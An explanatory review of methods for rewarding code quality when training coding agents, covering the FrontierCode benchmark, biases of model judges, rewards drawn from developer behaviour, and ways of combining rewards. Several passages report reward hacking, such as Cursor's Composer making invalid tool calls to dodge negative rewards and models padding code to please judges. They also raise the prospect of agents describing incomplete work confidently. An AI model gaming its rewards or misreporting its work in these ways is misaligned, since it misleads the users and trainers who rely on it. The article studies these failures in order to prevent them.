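Researchers at ETH Zurich and ByteDance used a rubric-based reward model to train a coding agent. People wrote criteria for behaviour the agent should show or avoid while working on an issue. The reward model scored the agent's attempts against these criteria, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on the high-scoring attempts. They report that this led to fewer unwanted habits and better test results than filtering attempts by tests alone. Because the scores are used to select examples for the agent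 to imitate, the agent has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's weaknesses than in reinforcement learning. The criteria mainly concern how the agent works, so meeting them doesn't guarantee code that is easy to change.

Raghavendra and colleagues leave training on their rubrics to future work. The difficulties they name include reward hacking and deciding which of an agent's many steps deserves credit.

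### FrontierCode: what maintainers would merge

The most detailed written standard for acceptable code comes from a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, with criteria written by more than 20 of the projects' maintainers. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models.

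Each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task. The task descriptions are short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and come with the project's general instructions for testing and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The maintainers then turned their standards into criteria that a program or a model can check:

| What the criterion covers | How the benchmark checks it | What counts as a pass |
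|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests | All tests pass |
| Correct behaviour when solutions may differ widely | A model adapts the tests or code to fit the patch, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| Existing features, build and style rules | Runs the project's own commands | No command reports an error |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code | They fail |
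| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much; a model may also check where | The change stays within the limits |
| Code quality | A model reads the diff with a written instruction | Its score reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the original code is a good way to detect empty tests. If a test for a bug fix also passes on the faulty program, it doesn't detect the bug. The check is weaker for new features, because a test that calls `newsletter([])` and checks nothing would still fail on the original program, where the function doesn't exist yet.

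The scope criterion avoids one of the problems with rewarding small diffs because it only limits the size of a change, so a patch gains nothing by being shorter than the limit. Adapting the tests helps when a strict test would reject a correct patch over the name of a function. But it also lets a model influence whether a patch is judged correct, and a careless adaptation could hide a real bug.

Maintainers label each criterion in the rubric as a blocker or a non-blocker. A criterion is a blocker if they would refuse to merge a patch that fails it, for example because the patch has a bug, performs poorly or makes changes outside the permitted scope. Most style and readability criteria are non-blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric that it meets.

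One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the error stream. The agent must use it for every warning in the program, and some warnings have several lines. The example below shows the difference in shortened form:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
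```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will send half of the message to the file and half to the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, so it failed a blocker. The maintainer's reason is sound, though another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a small correction.

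### Checking the rubrics

Lu and colleagues describe several checks on the criteria. The task's author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the rubric if that solution fails. Next, the author writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores are properly spread out. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and either reviewer can send it back.

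This is much more careful than having a model write the rubric and using it unchecked. But the announcement doesn't report how often two maintainers of the same project would agree on the blockers. METR's maintainers often rejected human patches that their projects had already merged, so some of the blockers may be personal preferences.

The announcement's main accuracy figure is also unclear. In one place it is a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another it is 81% fewer misclassifications, which would include false negatives, than other leading benchmarks. Either would be a large improvement, but SWE-bench Pro is a low standard because OpenAI later judged about three in ten of its tasks to be broken.

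In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version, which draws its tasks from 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found unusual cases that the original developers had missed.

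The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request doesn't state but that an agent could infer from the request and the code. For example, if the user reports a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Such criteria detect some omissions that a checklist based only on the request would miss. They also make scope harder to judge, because the agent has to distinguish a second instance of the bug from unrelated code it should leave alone.

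### FrontierCode's results and its maker

Models have improved quickly on this standard, and Cognition has made it harder. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks of the first version and 34.3% on the 100 hardest. The next table gives later results from Cognition, including those in its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026).

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0, October | Version 2.0, November |
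|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 43.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | – |
| SWE-2.1 (Cognition) | – | – | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 | – | – | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | – |

These scores combine quality and correctness. A patch gets zero if it has a bug or if it works but fails a quality blocker, so a low score could come from either kind of failure.

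Cognition writes the benchmark, runs it and competes on it. It keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for other developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the scores on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm Cognition's results.

The results for Cognition's own models give some idea of whether this matters. SWE-2's gains from training carried over to the new version, where it led Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, by 6.2 points, compared with 5.8 on the old one. SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, but Kimi K3 fell just as sharply, so the drop is weak evidence that SWE-2 was particularly suited to the older tasks.

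SWE-2.1's results are harder to interpret. Cognition trained it from Kimi K3 too, and it scores more than twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0. But on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which comes from other developers, Kimi K3.1 scores higher, at 59.7% to 50.0%. Cognition's training may particularly improve the judgement that maintainers value, or its training tasks may just resemble its benchmark. Cognition attributes much of the gain in coding to training on general intelligence and long tasks. An outside group could help settle the question by having maintainers review both models' patches without knowing their origin, as METR did with other models.

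### What companies report about quality graders in training

Cognition has used rubrics in training since at least October 2025. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues argue that rewarding only correctness leads to verbose code with too many try-catch blocks. They say they therefore trained SWE-1.5 with three kinds of grader, using all three on many tasks: ordinary tests, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a web browser.

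The company also describes "reward hardening", in which human experts try to cheat the graders so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. It reports that several rounds of this greatly reduced false positives, but calls the results early. It trained SWE-1.5 on a fairly small scale and expected later models to show stronger effects on code quality. The announcement includes no measurement of code quality and no comparison with a model trained without the rubrics.

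Later announcements report large gains on FrontierCode. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that their model scored 42.3% on version 1.1, compared with 30.1% for the model they started from. They also changed the training data, algorithm and infrastructure, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from quality graders. The reward in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for the cost of the attempt. It has no separate term for quality, so quality could affect the reward only through the definition of success.

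Cosine, which also sells a coding agent, is more specific about the faults it penalises. In *Training Against Slop* (2026), the company says it trained its model Lumen Outpost with penalties for needless complexity, duplicating existing functions, unused code and departing from the project's conventions, and with rewards for small patches and reuse of existing code. It graded each edit together with the surrounding codebase, so in principle its graders could detect that `clean_address` repeats `normalize_email`.

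Cosine reports that its model scores 5.6 percentage points higher on a benchmark called Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. It also describes this as an improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. Cosine doesn't publish the weights or specify which checks use a model judge. It also doesn't compare the result with the same training without the penalties, so the gain might come partly from further training on coding tasks in general.

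### Length, comments and style

Model judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) lengthened answers by repeating their content in other words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. Those judges are now old, and the answers were ordinary chat. But even a small bias matters in training, because a model can learn to exploit it over thousands of attempts.

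*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, reports that models gamed judges of static code by writing more code, while a judge that used the running program resisted this. A judge that only reads code may give credit for forty extra lines that add an export feature, because it can't click the export button to check that the feature works.

However, using the program doesn't reveal faults that leave its behaviour unchanged, such as a duplicated function. A trainer who wants to reward maintainability still needs a judge that reads the code, and such a judge is vulnerable to padding. To detect padding, the trainer could compare the length of the code before and after training, and check whether the judge prefers a padded copy of the same program.

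Comments and names can mislead judges too. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, changed programs without changing their behavior, for instance by renaming variables or adding a comment that claimed the code was correct. The changes raised or lowered the scores given by every judge they tested, across five programming languages. Having the judge write test cases before scoring didn't remove the bias. A trainer could delete all comments before the judge reads the code, but then the judge could no longer tell whether the comments are useful.

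Judges can also disagree with the developers whose standards they are meant to apply. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded the fixes that projects had merged, the fixes averaged 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics and 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. They often lost points for changing the code in a different place from the one the rubric specified. Passing patches from Qwen3-32B, which is much weaker at programming than the maintainers, typically scored between 0.85 and 1 on Sonnet's rubrics. This doesn't prove that the judge prefers the model's work, because the human and model scores cover different problems, and Qwen3-32B mostly passed the easier ones. A fairer test would grade the human and the model patch for the same issue and ask the project's maintainers which they would merge.

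## Learning from what developers do with the code

Maintainers decide every day which patches to merge, and users of coding assistants constantly accept, correct or discard generated code. These decisions leave records that a trainer could turn into rewards without paying anybody to grade patches. Some arrive within seconds, while others take months:

| Signal | Rough delay | What it can reflect | What else affects it |
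|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts or undoes a suggestion | Seconds to an hour | Diff size, since unwanted edits annoy users | Whether the code looks right at a glance |
| User complains or corrects | Minutes to hours | Missing requirements and unrequested additions | Whether the user notices the fault |
| Reviewer comments | Hours to days | All three qualities | Difficulty of the change, reviewer's spare time |
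| Project merges the change | Minutes to weeks | All three, in a single yes or no | Strictness of the review, who submitted the change |
| Somebody reverts (undoes) the change | Days to weeks | Mostly serious bugs | Whether a small repair is easier |
| Code survives unchanged | Months | Maintainability, loosely | How often anybody works on that file |

GRPO doesn't suit these signals well because it compares several attempts at the same task, but a developer normally sees one attempt and reacts to it once. Trainers therefore need methods that can learn from a single good or bad outcome.

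### Accepted suggestions

The fastest signal comes from code completion, where an editor suggests the next edit and the developer presses Tab to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how Cursor trains its completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In simplified form, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

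expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

Acceptance is a crude signal of a suggestion's quality. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, a suggestion counts as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. This means a suggestion is marked as rejected if the developer stops to answer the phone, and as accepted even if the developer presses Tab and then rewrites half of it.

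What developers type afterwards contains more information. In an early account, *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, Dong (2024) explains that the company Augment trained a reward model on the sequence of text changes in developers' editors. Dong reports that this improved results on an internal benchmark as much as doubling the model's size. In the text, Dong also equates the gain with that from ten times as much fine-tuning data, but in a chart caption, with that from only twice as much training data. Dong doesn't specify which behaviour counts as approval.

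*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's next edit as the correct answer and rewards a model for predicting it. If the edit doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the training example teaches the model to suggest nothing. More than 20,000 developers at Ant Group use the system, and its effective acceptance rate for edits is 43.44%. But a model trained this way also learns any bad habits the developers have, such as copying helper functions.

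### The Qwen team's training on complaints

An agent's work is usually too large to accept or reject with one key, but the user's next message often judges it. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team extracted these judgments from 125,528 company conversations, the same ones in which it counted omissions. The team removed the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs, then had a model label each round as positive, neutral or negative. The model had to quote the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when the signal was unclear. It also recorded its confidence and whether the user's judgment was fair, because a user can reject work that followed the instructions exactly.

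Of the follow-up messages, 20% criticised the assistant, 76.6% were neutral and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. The complaint rate also depends on what counts as a complaint. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, users pushed back in half of all turns, but that figure includes interruptions and reports of failures.

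Suppose a user replies to the incomplete `newsletter` function with "You forgot the error for an empty list." The judge would label the round negative, and the label would apply to every token of the response, including the code for the three requirements the model met.

This may explain why the team's simplest method was so sensitive to the weight it gave criticised responses. The method trained a model to imitate all the responses but gave less weight to the tokens in criticised ones. When every response had full weight, the model solved an average of 41.8% of tasks on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Reducing the weight of criticised responses to 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but reducing it to 0.5 lowered the average to 35.1%, and leaving those responses out gave 37.2%. The team concludes that criticised responses still contain useful material.

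Its better method, Span-KTO, makes criticised responses less likely instead of just imitating them less. For each response that a user praised or criticised, the trainer calculates:

score = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the original model)

margin = score − running average of the scores

loss if praised = −λ₁ × σ(β × margin)

loss if criticised = −λ₂ × σ(−β × margin)

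Here σ is the same function as in PRepair's edit penalty, β controls how sharply the loss responds to the margin, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of praise and criticism. Training reduces the loss by making praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. Because σ flattens out, training has little further effect on a response that is already far less likely than before. The model learns from neutral responses by ordinary imitation. These formulas use only the user's verdict, not the judge's opinion of whether it was fair.

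Span-KTO scored higher than plain imitation on all five benchmarks the team used. The score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 62.3% to 67.4% on OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow instructions. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, from 14.8% to 28.1%. The paper's introduction calls all five benchmarks internal, but three are SWE-bench sets, and its detailed description calls only Aone-bench internal, so outsiders can't check the largest gain. Aone-bench may also resemble the company's own conversations more closely than the other benchmarks do. The comparison uses the best version of each model from its training run, which could exaggerate the scores.

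Most of these results measure whether the model solves the task, not how good its code is. The team also had an agent score the models' work on SWE-bench Verified for faults such as omissions and unrequested actions. On solved tasks, the scores for six kinds of fault improved by only 0.5% to 6.8%. On unsolved tasks, the largest improvements were in efficiency (34.5%) and communication (26.5%). Training on complaints seems to have made failures less frustrating, but these scores are only weak evidence that it made working code more complete.

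### Training an agent on live use

The Qwen team trained on recorded conversations, while Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on users' reactions to the version they are currently using. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a comparison run on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post gives no margins of error and no measure of code quality.

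Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

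Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That "if" is a big assumption, because users react to what they notice, so the reward favours work that pleases them at the time. The version of `load_prices` that hides errors would draw fewer complaints than the one that stops at the third line. An agent could also reduce complaints by describing incomplete work confidently.

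Users can keep an edit without examining it. In *SWE-chat*, users committed 59% of the code that agents produced. But in 41% of sessions the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and some of those users may have kept whatever it produced.

### Review comments and merges

A reviewer's comment can identify a fault precisely. "Use `normalize_email` here" is about maintainability, and "Why did you change this file?" is about diff size. The number of comments is much less informative. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones. Codex's pull requests received the fewest of the five, perhaps because developers give it simpler tasks. A reward for few comments would also rise whenever reviewers stopped reading the code. A trainer could instead use a model judge to sort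 comments by the fault they describe, much as the Qwen team sorted complaints.

A merge seems to be a stronger sign of approval, but developers often merge AI-written code with little or no visible review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' performance improvements and 65% of human ones. The median time to merge was 0.03 hours (under two minutes) for the agents' changes and 2.65 hours for the human ones. Two minutes leaves little time for review, though some developers may have checked the agent's work before it opened the pull request.

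How closely code is reviewed also depends on who submits it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference: in 332 active repositories, the share of merged pull requests with a human review was 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. There was no consistent gap when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

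### What a flat merge or revert rate can show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

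| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The small drop in the merge rate is reassuring only if reviewers kept the same standard, and they may not have. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Late in the study, the company also began allowing automatic approval based on AI review, so a model trained on merges there would partly learn to produce code that passes AI review.

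Reverts are more informative because they should increase if weaker review lets bad code through. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 14 days of merging AI-written code. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They don't rule out some loss of quality, because these measures miss many defects and don't measure maintainability. For example, the duplicate `clean_address` function wouldn't cause a revert or a quick bug fix.

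A rate can also fall while the amount of work grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the revert rate fell even though developers had more changes to undo. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes, which could also lower the revert rate.

### How long the code survives

*Will It Survive?* (2026) tests whether developers soon replace agents' code. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. With each pull request weighted equally, developers were about 17% less likely at any given time to modify an agent's line than a human line of the same age (hazard ratio 0.83).

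That doesn't show that the agents' code was better, because a file's size and recent changes predicted modification more accurately than the code itself did. A reward for survival would even favor the duplicate `clean_address`, which stays untouched when somebody updates `normalize_email`. A model trained on survival might learn to put new code in files that rarely change instead of improving the ones that change often.

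The results also depend on how researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up, reports no difference between agent and human code in the first 14 days (hazard ratio 1.01). Including copied third-party code and generated files raised the share of human lines that developers modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, because those files held 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines.

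A long delay makes credit assignment very difficult. If somebody rewrites a function after three months, the cause could be a poor design, a new requirement or somebody else's change. The model will also have changed by then, and Jain explains that Cursor's method needs reactions to the current model because the calculation no longer holds after an update. With a release every five hours, a 90-day outcome would reflect code from a model 432 versions old.

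Privacy is another obstacle, because following code for months requires continued access to the repository. Augment doesn't train on customers' proprietary code. It uses its own development data and contributions from users who opt in, which may leave out many of the large, old codebases where maintainability matters most.

### A scorer trained on merges and survival

One way around the delay is to train a model to predict the outcome from a record of the agent's work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, did this with 151,837 segments from real use of the OpenHands agent. A segment runs from a user's request until the agent finishes. Their measure of survival covers only the period up to the merge:

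survival = lines from the segment in the final merged change ÷ all lines the segment added or modified

If the agent writes 40 lines and 30 remain in the merged change, survival is 0.75. Survival credits each segment separately, while a merge credits them all equally. But only 4% of segments had a survival label and 6% had a merge label. So the researchers also trained the scorer to predict 24 features that a model judge could label in every segment, such as incomplete work, unrequested changes and user frustration.

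On new segments, the scorer trained on survival had a ROC-AUC of 0.69 and the one trained on merges had 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better signal, but its advantage is uncertain because the figures were 0.65 and 0.64 without the 24 extra features. Scorers trained only on benchmark tasks got 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merges. The researchers take this to mean that passing tests is a poor guide to real outcomes, but the benchmark-trained scorer may simply have been bad, since it also did worse than chance at choosing solutions on SWE-bench.

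They then fine-tuned a coding model on equally large sets of segments and tested it on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified:

| Training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 233 |
| Random segments | 231 |
| Segments that the scorer ranked highest | 239 |
| Segments whose code survived completely | 252 |

The scorer's gain of six problems could easily be chance. Real survival labels did better, but only segments with committed code can have them, while the random set also included segments without any. Their gain could therefore come partly from training on finished coding work. Comparing segments whose code survived with segments whose code was committed but didn't survive would separate the two effects.

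## Combining the signals into one reward

A trainer who measures maintainability, diff size and missing requirements has several scores for each attempt, in addition to the test results. GRPO needs a single advantage per attempt, so the trainer has to decide how much each score counts.

### Weighted sums and gates

The simplest method is to give each number a weight and add them up:

reward = w₁ × tests + w₂ × quality

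Masud and colleagues found that fixed sums like this are common, and trainers still use them. For example, *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds a linter's score to three other components.

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for tests and 0.6 for quality. One program fails its tests but has a perfect quality score, and another passes with a quality of only 0.2:

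failing program: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60

passing program: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The failing program wins. The risk is real, because REAL's early training on quality alone collapsed into trivial code.

Swapping the weights, to 0.6 for tests and 0.4 for quality, solves the problem if the test result is either 0 or 1, because a failing program then scores at most 0.4 and a passing one at least 0.6. The problem remains if the trainer uses the share of tests passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten with perfect quality would score 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94, while one that passes all ten with a quality of 0.5 would score 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80.

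A gate solves the problem in both cases:

reward = 0.4 + 0.6 × quality, if all tests pass

reward = 0, otherwise

The passing program still earns 0.52, but the failing one now earns nothing. Masud and colleagues recommend this approach, because a good score on a proxy should never make up for code that doesn't work.

The fixed 0.4 for working code matters because a correct program can otherwise earn no more than a broken one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), which compares several ways of combining correctness with speed, points out that under some gates a correct but slow program can get the same reward as a broken one. Similarly, in Kadam's GRPO experiment, a working program with one analyser finding earns no more than a program that crashes.

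*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting rewards with gating them on mathematics problems. The researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is much easier than getting it right. Reducing the weight of the length reward by a quarter or a half changed the share of overlong responses on AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. When the researchers used GRPO with a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

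A gate is also only as reliable as its tests. The `set` patch that hid Ann's duplicate passes them, so it would receive its full quality score, while a good patch that fails a faulty test would receive no reward. If a model never solves a task, it also learns nothing about quality from that task.

A more cautious version applies the penalty only where the model already succeeds most of the time:

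reward = tests − penalty, if at least a share t of the group passes

reward = tests, otherwise

PRepair's edit penalty works this way, with t at 80%.

### Normalising each signal separately

GRPO can lose information when it normalises the sum of several rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards, which could be for passing the tests and avoiding copied code. If the first attempt earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, so meeting both goals counts for no more than meeting one.

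Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) ÷ standard deviation of r₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂) ÷ standard deviation of r₂

With both weights at 1, the second attempt now gets +1 in the first group and +2 in the second. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger.

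With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal when three attempts each earn exactly one of the two rewards, though Liu and colleagues also say that it recovers one in this case. If two attempts only pass the tests and the third only avoids copied code, the normalised test rewards are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The normalised rewards for avoiding copied code are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so each attempt's rewards sum to zero.

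Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, object that GDPO's weights are fixed, however much or little each reward varies in a group. Their method gives more influence to rewards that vary more:

adjusted weight = w × standard deviation ÷ sum of (w × standard deviation) over all rewards

Substituting this into the advantage formula gives the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean, divided by a different number. The method therefore ranks the attempts in a group exactly as a weighted sum does, but makes smaller updates when the rewards conflict.

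For a group that contains only the two programs from the first example, the methods give these advantages, with GDPO's shown before its batch step:

| Method | Failing program, quality 1.0 | Passing program, quality 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Weights adjusted for variation (DVAO) | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Gate | −1.00 | +1.00 |

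Both newer methods still favour the failing program, though less strongly. Normalisation controls how much each signal influences training, but it can't replace a gate.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 24,000 programming problems. They rewarded the share of tests passed, short responses (only if every test passed) and, in some runs, code that compiles and runs without an error. These are the results on CodeContests, one of their four test sets:

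| Rewards and method | Tests passed | Overlong responses | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and length, GRPO | 63.2% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Tests and length, GDPO | 65.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| All three, GRPO | 65.6% | 19.3% | 3.9% |
| All three, GDPO | 65.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% |

The choice of rewards had a larger effect on errors than the choice of method. Adding the third reward reduced the share of programs with errors by more than ten percentage points, while switching to GDPO reduced it by about one. None of the three rewards measures maintainability, diff size or missing requirements.

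Jiang and colleagues got very different results with GDPO. On mathematics problems, it reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%, although 97.8% of the responses met the length limit. Their own method reached 42.2%, and a plain weighted sum reached 39.0%. Separate normalisation may not have caused the drop, because GDPO without its batch step reached 38.8%. But Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the batch step sometimes made training fail. Jiang and colleagues ran GDPO themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

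Adding up overlapping signals can also penalise one fault several times. *CorrGRPO* (2026) combines seven rewards for code, four of which form a chain: valid syntax, compiling, running and passing. A program with a single syntax error loses all four. Quality signals overlap too, since copying a block of code can increase the number of changed lines, the complexity and the duplication score, and a sum would penalise the copying three times. *CorrGRPO* adjusts the normalisation for correlations between rewards.

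*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the more basic objection that normalising rewards separately is still a form of weighting, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other during training.

### Three answers to one request

The `newsletter` request has four requirements and tests for only three of them. No test checks that the function raises `NoRecipients` when nobody is left. Suppose the club's program already has this function in another file:

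```python
def reminders(members, event):
    chosen = [m for m in members if m.subscribed and event in m.events]
    emails = {m.email.lower() for m in chosen}
    if not emails:
        raise NoRecipients()
    return sorted(emails)
```

Candidate A is the three-line `newsletter` from before, which omits the error. Candidate B meets all four requirements by copying the last four lines of `reminders`:

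```python
def newsletter(members):
    chosen = [m for m in members if m.subscribed]
    emails = {m.email.lower() for m in chosen}
    if not emails:
        raise NoRecipients()
    return sorted(emails)
```

Candidate C moves those lines into a function that both callers share:

```python
def addresses(chosen):
    emails = {m.email.lower() for m in chosen}
    if not emails:
        raise NoRecipients()
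    return sorted(emails)

def newsletter(members):
    return addresses([m for m in members if m.subscribed])

# In the other file
def reminders(members, event):
    return addresses([m for m in members if m.subscribed and event in m.events])
```

Leaving out blank lines and imports, A changes 3 lines, B changes 6 and C changes 13, because C also replaces the body of `reminders`. All three pass the tests. The trainer starts with a reward of 1 for passing and subtracts 0.02 per changed line, then adds a penalty of 0.25 per missing requirement, and finally one of 0.05 per copied line (counting only runs of at least three lines):

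| Candidate | Tests and diff size | With requirements | With duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits the error | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B: copies code | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| C: shares a function | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The incomplete program scores highest under the first reward, the copy under the second and the shared function under the third. Even the third reward ranks the incomplete program slightly above the complete copy, and its ranking is fragile. If the diff penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.03 per line, the incomplete program (A) earns 0.66, the copy (B) 0.62 and the shared function (C) 0.61, so the shared function drops from first place to last. This is a good reason to report how sensitive results are to the weights, as Masud and colleagues ask researchers to do.

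A more robust design would give no reward to a program that misses a requirement and would replace the diff penalty with a size limit, much like the blockers in FrontierCode. With a limit of 20 lines, A earns 0, B earns 0.80 and C earns 1, and C scores higher than B for any penalty on copied lines. But the model could then pad its patches up to the limit, and a requirement check that wrongly failed a complete program would reduce its reward to 0.

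Some maintainers would still prefer B, because nobody asked for a change to `reminders` and a mistake there could break a working feature. They might accept the copy now and clean it up in a separate pull request. No formula can settle whether a task permits refactoring, so the trainer has to decide that before choosing the weights.

Experiments have also found that improving one quality can harm another. Adding a complexity term to Zhu and colleagues' edit reward made the model's edits larger. Kadam cites a project in which repeatedly revising code for security made it overengineered, and training on that code made models less useful. Kadam also notes that REAL measured security and maintainability on separate tasks, so its results can't show whether improving one harmed the other. None of these projects rewarded maintainability, small diffs and complete requirements together.

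### What continued training does to a combined reward

Early in training, a model can raise a combined reward by writing better code. As those gains run out, more of the increase comes from whichever term is easiest to raise. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics training, a smaller model reached the full length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell.

Measurement errors also matter more as the attempts become more alike. Suppose the real quality of a model's attempts varies by 0.5 at first and the judge's errors are around 0.05. The highest-scoring attempts will mostly be the best ones. If training narrows the differences in quality to 0.02, the same errors determine which attempts get a positive advantage, and the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

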